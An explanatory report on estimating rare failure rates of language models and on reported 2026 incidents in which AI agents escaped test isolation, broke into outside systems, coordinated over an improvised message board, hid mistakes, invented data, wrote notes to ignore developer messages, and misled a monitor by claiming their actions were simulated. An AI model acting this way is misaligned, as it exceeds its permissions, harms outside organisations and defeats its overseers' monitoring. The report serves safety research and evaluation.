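Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tuned a small model, which had to keep a password secret in a game, so that its worst failures lay closer to the line. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, or at least similar ones. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

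### Estimating very small probabilities

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much testers can miss when they look at a single answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around refusals. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

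| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looks only slightly safer than Llama-3.1-8B after one try, but after 10,000 the difference is large.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid taking 10,000 samples every time. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. The copy gives harmful answers often enough that a few hundred samples include many of them. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe copy. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original would give a harmful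 answer.

Suppose, to simplify, that there is only one harmful answer. The original model gives it once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy gives it half the time, so the answer's weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's rate. If the original were sampled 500 times instead, it would give no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

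If the copy is too unlike the original, a few answers get enormous weights and dominate the average. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a copy that fails often but otherwise stays close to the original. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and some of their estimates are below 1 in a billion.

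The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the worst of the rewrites. A developer who tested only the original wording would not have found this higher risk, however many answers they sampled.

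### The riskiest of n queries

Let F(t) be the share of queries whose risk is no higher than t. If n future queries are independent draws from the same source, the chance that at least one has a risk above t is:

1 − F(t)^n

Suppose that one query in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, so F(10%) is 0.999. The chance of seeing at least one such query is 9.5% in 100 queries, 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000.

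Angell and colleagues tested this formula on the 7,725 rewritten requests. They estimated F from a random 30% and used it to reliably predict the worst risks in the other 70%. But each request had 25 versions, and the split was random, so nearly every request in the 70% had another version in the 30%. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict risks for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

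The formula also can't predict queries worse than the worst one in the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries has a risk above t, the estimate of F(t) is 1, so the formula puts the chance of a query above t at zero for any n. But 2,300 clean tests are compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 0.13% of queries being above t. At that rate, the chance of meeting at least one in the next 5,400 is 99.9%. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to estimate the risk beyond the worst test query, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own, better risk estimates in that fit.

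### A forecast checked against real use

Neither group compared its forecasts with what happened after a real release, but OpenAI has done so with a simpler method. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last answer with one written by the new model. They measured failure rates in the new answers and later compared them with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

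The simulation correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common 92% of the time. A set of prompts chosen because they had made earlier models fail did so 54% of the time, about the same as chance. These figures cover failures whose rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, where the two methods could be compared. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

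A harder baseline to beat is the simple guess that the new model will fail as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation was more accurate than the simple guess for 11 of 20 kinds of failure, but no more accurate overall. Among the kinds of failure whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate for 8 of 11.

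The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the software in the simulation and the software users had. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

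This is good evidence that developers can forecast fairly common failures. It doesn't test forecasts of failures too rare to appear in the simulation, because the simulation counts failures directly. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

### Where the assumptions fail

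The methods of Jones and Angell both need a failure that somebody can name in advance, future queries that resemble past ones, and a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use. The first requirement is the hardest to meet for an unprecedented harm. Jones and colleagues had to choose a sentence or keyword to look for, and Angell and colleagues needed a judge that could recognise a harmful answer. A developer can name some precursors of a catastrophe, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, and estimate their probability. But those estimates leave out paths to catastrophe that nobody has thought of, as the reactor models left out the flood at Fukushima.

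One partial remedy is to search the answers for kinds of failure that aren't yet on any list. Williams and colleagues applied OpenAI's automated search in retrospect and report that it would have found calculator hacking before release. A similar search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of failure. They calculate that this result rules out new kinds occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations, if there are at most ten such kinds and the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. The rule of three alone would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it assumes the search never misses a case.

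The second requirement is harder to meet for agents. What an agent sees at step 50 depends on what it did in the first 49, so its inputs are not independent draws from a fixed pool. The harm may also come from a sequence of actions that each look harmless. Importance sampling is harder too, because the weights multiply from step to step. If each step's weight can vary by a factor of two, the product over 20 steps can vary by a factor of about a million.

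Simulating an agent's work also means simulating the files and services it uses, because an unreleased model acting on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these tools' responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code and other records, a third model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind for agents doing coding work inside the company.

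Elicitation probabilities measured on one generation of models no longer apply to the next. The developer can measure new ones before release, but only on queries that people wrote for the old model. The queries that the new model receives may differ, because a more capable model attracts new uses and people who want to misuse it adapt to whatever it refuses. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from fairly similar models and are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

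A model's estimated failure rate can depend on the queries used to test it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts from the vocabulary of a second model and estimated how often they led to extremely long or repetitive answers. At each stage, they kept the prompts that gave the worst results and tried similar ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates should not be read as rates in real use.

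The third requirement fails if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Every elicitation probability is then too low, and more test queries don't help, just as a million dependent trials can provide no more evidence than one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classed at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations. Building simulations from real conversations therefore removes most of the obvious clues, but it can't show how a model would behave in a situation absent from those conversations, such as a real opportunity to escape its developer's control.

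## What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their own records in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, each learned that AI agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. Much of the evidence was already in their transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did during one run. Some of it dated from January, and OpenAI's staff had seen part of it weeks before the worst damage.

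### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

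| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet in training runs that allowed neither | One team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service | The security team closed the holes it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume |
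| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody connected OpenAI's agents to it |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Another security alert went off | Staff found that the agents were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, but by July 8 the agents had made a new one and were back on the internet. People had noticed a precursor but the organisation failed to use it, as at the Davis-Besse reactor.

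OpenAI conceded in its summary that some of these early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full technical report, which Sabin quotes, it wrote "could have". "Should" means the signals were clear enough to act on and the fault lay in how the company handled them, while "could" allows that they may have been ambiguous at the time. "Should" seems the better word for late May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The decision of June 27 is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts staff had investigated that spring and how many had proved harmless.

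OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran on many training runs and on most of the company's internal coding work, but not on these evaluations, so it detected nothing when models with reduced safeguards were trying to hack software. OpenAI found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so the result is more encouraging about a repeat of this incident than about an unfamiliar one.

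Counting uneventful runs would also have been misleading. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Most of the activity came from agents that used extremely high reasoning effort. Thousands of uneventful runs on easier tasks would have been very weak evidence about what these agents would do.

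The uneventful record of ordinary ChatGPT use was not much better evidence. OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The runs also weren't independent trials, because once the agents could exchange messages, one agent's discovery changed what all the others could do.

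### OpenAI's later disclosures and deadlines

On September 4, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written to the site. On September 5, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

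On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six further incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and uploaded files to public websites. An unreleased model kept summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 in which the model had written instructions to ignore the developer's messages.

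Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. But OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months, which would mean since mid-March. Both could be right if the October incident went unnoticed in the records for at least four months before staff found it.

OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. The procedure is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover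 such events.

These deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after confirming it, but about seven weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents misbehaving. Another new rule would do more to shorten that delay. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of June 27 had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have been expected to pause the evaluation by default.

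### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

Anthropic began to review its own records after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fortune (2026). It used AI agents to search 141,006 runs, by TechSpot's count, of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The agents found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Claude had been told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30.

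The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. In these transcripts they found that an early Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January, which brought the number of incidents to four.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

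Those four do not include an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it tested the model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search. AISI may have counted milder actions, but internet access probably explains much of the difference. All of AISI's runs had it, and many of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's search probably did not.

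Anthropic also found less serious behaviour in tests and in everyday use inside the company. In cases it reported on October 9, Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and the actions as much less severe than the break-ins. The White House still responded with a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

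In early August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's service by exploiting a weakness in it. The model had internet access because Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers, had misconfigured a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also cites a report that the model altered the other company's internal environment. Meta promised a full account after its investigation.

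Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also in tests that Irregular was running. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. These cases are therefore not independent evidence about each developer, because one faulty set-up gave several companies' models the same opportunity to break in, much as one wave disabled most of Fukushima's power supplies.

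### What 481 million transcripts rule out

Anthropic found nothing worse than the four incidents in 481 million transcripts. Let p be the chance that a transcript contains something worse, d the detection rate and n the number of transcripts. A search finds a worse incident in any one transcript with probability p × d, so the rule of three gives an upper bound for that product. The bound for p itself is:

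p = 3/(n × d)

With perfect detection, the bound is about 6 in a billion. If the search finds only one in ten such incidents, the bound is ten times higher.

The detection rate, d, also determines how many incidents the records could still contain after a search finds none. If they contain N incidents, the chance that the search misses all of them is (1 − d)^N. At a detection rate of 10%, that chance stays above 5% for up to 28 incidents.

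| Detection rate | 95% upper bound, per billion transcripts | Worse incidents the records could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 |
| 10% | 62 | 28 |
| 1% | 623 | 298 |

The bound holds even if harm is defined as "worse than the worst case found", a definition that makes any record look clean. If the transcripts are independent, the chance that none of n falls among the worst fraction p of all possible transcripts is (1 − p)^n, wherever that fraction begins. This is the formula behind the rule of three.

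The real detection rate is unknown, but Anthropic published some clues from testing an existing monitor on the first three incidents. The monitor is mainly meant to catch sabotage, but it should also catch unusually reckless behaviour.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. The monitor would have caught two other incidents, one involving Claude Opus 4.7 and one involving an unreleased research model, but it would have caught the second probably only because the model wrote about the harm it was doing.

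On this small sample, the monitor did worst on the most important incident. The search of 481 million transcripts did find the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewer did not make the same mistake there. But Anthropic already knew about that incident when it ran the search. Finding an unknown incident with equally persuasive reasoning would be a harder test.

The first pass limits the result further, because it selected only transcripts with signs of internet access. The other 472 million transcripts, which Claude did not review closely, could include one in which an agent damaged Anthropic's own systems without going online. The detection rate for that kind of harm may be close to zero. Such harm is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

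The count of 481 million transcripts also overstates the exposure, since Claude probably had no real chance to break into anything in most of them. If it had a chance in only about 141,000, the bound is 2 in 100,000 even with perfect detection, about 3,400 times higher than the bound from the full count.

Misbehaviour may get harder to detect in newer models. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. If the decline continues, developers could record fewer incidents each year while the true number stays the same or rises.

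### Why two searches can agree and both be wrong

There is a standard way to estimate how many cases two searches have both missed. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and its estimate is:

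total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and the wide search found four, including those three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean there are none left to find.

The numbers are much too small to support that conclusion. The wide search found all three incidents from the first search, but at 95% confidence its detection rate could still be as low as 37%. At that rate, finding four incidents would suggest a total of about 11. The two searches also weren't independent. Anthropic had identified all four incidents before the wide search began, and could hardly have accepted a search that missed them.

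Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Suppose Anthropic's records contained 20 serious incidents, and in 16 of them the model's reasoning was so persuasive that an AI reviewer would always accept it. If the first search found three of the other four and the wide search found all four, the estimated total would be 4 instead of 20. Two nets with the same wide mesh would undercount the fish in Sober's lake for the same reason. Even without a complete blind spot, an incident that is easy for one search to find is usually easy for the other, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

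Planting realistic fake incidents in the transcripts would measure the detection rate better, as long as some contained persuasive excuses. A developer could also compare its findings with records that someone else keeps. Hugging Face announced a break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, AISI documented its own runs, and the wiki kept a history of its edits. If a developer had already noticed most of the incidents that outsiders later reported, that would be good evidence of a high detection rate, since a victim's records don't depend on whether the model's reasoning sounds convincing.

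### Missing controls or early signs of lost control

According to Fried and Sabin, many security specialists have pointed out that basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's cases were not caused by a model's decision to break out. Anthropic believes that none of the four cases would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told the Associated Press in a story carried by PBS that the task is increasingly to govern what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval.

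Others see the incidents as precursors to a loss of human control over AI. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and thinks today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. According to Fried and Sabin, Anthropic's chief executive is among the technologists who fear the break-in was only the beginning. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its internal red lines, partly because the agents had reportedly operated on their own for days.

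The case for basic controls is strongest for the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, where a mistake had left the internet connection open. It is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents got through by exploiting previously unknown flaws and found new ways out after the July repairs. Even so, OpenAI could have isolated the tests more thoroughly or monitored them.

Researchers can also use a transcript to restart a model partway through an incident, change what it sees, and see whether it behaves differently. Anthropic's unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the setting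 was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These experiments led Anthropic to revise its first account. On July 30 it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that Anthropic should not have relied so much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

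According to Willison (2026), Google gave a similar reason for not disclosing its three incidents until the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It said Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped each time after identifying the target as real. Three stops out of three are reassuring, but a model that would carry on more than half the time could still stop three times in a row, so reruns would be more informative.

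Some of the evidence is less alarming. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond the task, coordinating with other agents or hiding what it had done. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. But OpenAI's records include both coordination and concealment, so finding neither in four incidents at Anthropic is little reassurance.

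The two readings are compatible. Better isolation makes it less likely that an agent gets access to outside systems, but it doesn't change what the agent will do if it gets access anyway. The incidents are precursors even if a simple fix would have prevented them, just as the Davis-Besse event was a precursor even though a better relief valve would have prevented it.

Newer models seem to behave better when they have the chance to do harm. In a simulation that Anthropic based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

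In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked, while a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. The uncertainty around that 38% suggests that it had about 50 runs. If each released model had as many, its clean result rules out only attack rates above about 6%.

### How the records looked in June 2026

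At the end of June 2026, the leading developers' public records contained nothing like the break-ins they disclosed that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "an unprecedented incident" in late July. But Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had already described milder cases of reckless behaviour, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer for users' credentials.

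By then, models at three or more developers had already gained unauthorised access to real systems.

| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September 9 |
| Google: Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI: agents get onto the internet and take over an internal service | May and June | Late May, in part | August |

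All three developers with such an incident had clean public records on this point at the end of June. The simplest estimate is that a developer with such an incident was as certain to have a clean record as one without, which gives the record a likelihood ratio of 1. But three cases are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 63% that such an incident would have become public by then, which would make the ratio 2.7. A regulator who started at even odds that a developer had had no such incident should therefore have put the probability between 50% and 73% after seeing a clean record. That range assumes the three cases are independent, and they may not be.

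The developers' own view was not much better. Anthropic's staff noticed none of the four incidents until they went looking for them. If they had the same independent chance of noticing each incident as it happened, zero out of four rules out only a chance above 53%, at 95% confidence. At OpenAI, some people knew that agents were getting onto the internet, but the leaders responsible for the July outage did not know about the message board. If a manager had asked them for a list of serious agent incidents, the list might have been empty.

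Because the developers had kept the transcripts, they could at least go back and correct the record. AI developers need to wait before they count a year as clean, as the nuclear insurers do before they refund premiums. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, so a log with no serious incidents for the second half of 2026 won't deserve much confidence until well into 2027, and then only if somebody has searched the transcripts again.

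## AI developers' past releases and promises as evidence of conduct

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and declined to release it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months. It then saw no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared, and people still disagree about what that shows about later releases.

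### What OpenAI found while it held GPT-2 back

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, each with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the last. The later findings come from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Fears of misuse, but no data yet |
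| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model, since the public already had one that was nearly as convincing. This was a better argument than the lack of misuse, because it compared the new model directly with the one already public.

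The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 was weak evidence because OpenAI had not yet released the largest version, so the public record mostly concerned weaker ones. Misuse would also have been hard to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose GPT-2 had written 100 of every 100,000 posts on a website, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both machine and human writing. It would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts and 4,995 human ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI thought a usable detector probably needed to be at least 99.9% accurate, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

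Misuse was certainly possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism.

### The argument for gradual release

By 2025 OpenAI had adopted iterative deployment, its term for releasing models step by step, as a general principle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways AI could become as capable as people. If it happened in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. If it happens through a series of gradually better systems, the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". Each release shows how people use and misuse a model, and gives society time to adapt.

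OpenAI now describes its caution over GPT-2 as an example of the first picture. Miles Brundage, who worked on that release and later led the company's policy research, disagreed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports Brundage's view that the staged release was iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden jump. Brundage feared that the new account would make concerns look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The lack of misuse can't settle this dispute, because one would expect it whether GPT-2 was never dangerous or the delay gave other people time to prepare.

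Developers learn most from iterative deployment when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, during limited internal use, got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored access under closer monitoring. OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It probably did, but if the model had behaved perfectly, staff would have had no failures to build tests from and only slightly more reason for confidence.

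Iterative deployment therefore depends on early failures that are small enough to survive and similar to the ones the next system might produce. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that it works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction by AI, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) that the company's plan rests on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should have to prove. OpenAI partly concedes the point, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

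### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for handling risks as they appear. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people work, and argue that organisations don't give important decisions to a system that hasn't proved itself in less critical jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything bigger.

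Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety is often good for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its true probability is above zero. Research might resolve that uncertainty, as further measurements did for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in early 2025. Meanwhile, the paper recommends that governments concentrate on resilience, for example through early warning systems and better computer security, and avoid limiting who can build powerful models.

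*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay by the same two authors, criticizes the probability estimates used in the debate. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, such as the accident records of similar drivers. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to a large one. No past event resembles human extinction by AI closely enough to support a similar estimate. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median AI expert still put the chance of such an extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

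A forecaster's track record doesn't show whom to believe either. One forecaster might always report the true probability, while another does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. It would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be reasonably sure that the first would come out ahead on the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy.

These are good reasons to distrust any precise estimate, including a very low one. If no reference class supports a 10% chance of extinction, none supports a one-in-a-million chance either, and a few years without a catastrophe don't supply the missing data.

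The claim that systems must first prove themselves in small jobs is more helpful, but it assumes that small jobs test the behaviour that matters in large ones and that customers will be cautious. Customers' caution could not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened in the developers' own tests.

### Precedent, proof and changed conditions

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, think AI companies are prone to the same drift that led NASA to accept damaged seals. In their view, each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. They want companies to treat past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

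One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had it certified as a variant of the 737, which had been in service for five decades. But the MAX had new software that could push its nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane while letting it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The 737's long record included no flights with this software.

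The absence of disaster is evidence of safety, though usually very weak evidence, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling this inference "logically invalid". They acknowledge that their study can't show how often organisations drift in this way without a disaster, because all three cases they chose ended in one.

Past releases stop being a good guide when a model gains new capabilities or access, or when people oversee it less closely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries something harmful in one run out of 10,000. In a tenth of those attempts it has access to something it could damage, in a tenth of those it has the skill to succeed, and staff or software stop 99% of the attempts that remain. The model then causes harm in one run out of 100 million, but that would rise to one in 10,000 if it always had the access and skill and nothing stopped it.

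| Conditions | Attempts per million runs | Expected harms per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 0.01 |
| The model always has the skill | 100 | 0.1 |
| The model always has access | 100 | 0.1 |
| Oversight stops only half the attempts | 100 | 0.5 |
| All three changes | 100 | 50 |

Under the old conditions, a million runs would have a 99% chance of producing no harm. After all three changes, the developer should expect 50 harms in the next million, although the model is no more inclined to misbehave than before. In practice, the changes may also reinforce one another, since a more capable model may be better at avoiding oversight. If the developer had counted attempts instead of harms, it would have had about 100 warnings.

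Deliberate restrictions also limit what a clean safety record can show. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when the members of a treaty that caps the computing power for training a model should relax the cap. One option is to wait for a period without AI-related incidents. Finke thinks an incident would be a reason to keep the cap, but that the absence of incidents is only weak evidence for relaxing it, because development without the cap might not be safe. Anyone who wanted to prolong the treaty could also cause incidents deliberately.

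This evidence could be weak. The regulator's two developers have yearly chances of catastrophe of 0.1% and 2%. If a cap cut both chances to a tenth of those values, the likelihood ratio for five clean years would fall from 1.10 to 1.01. A more effective cap makes clean years weaker evidence of what would happen without it.

### Promises kept, changed and dropped

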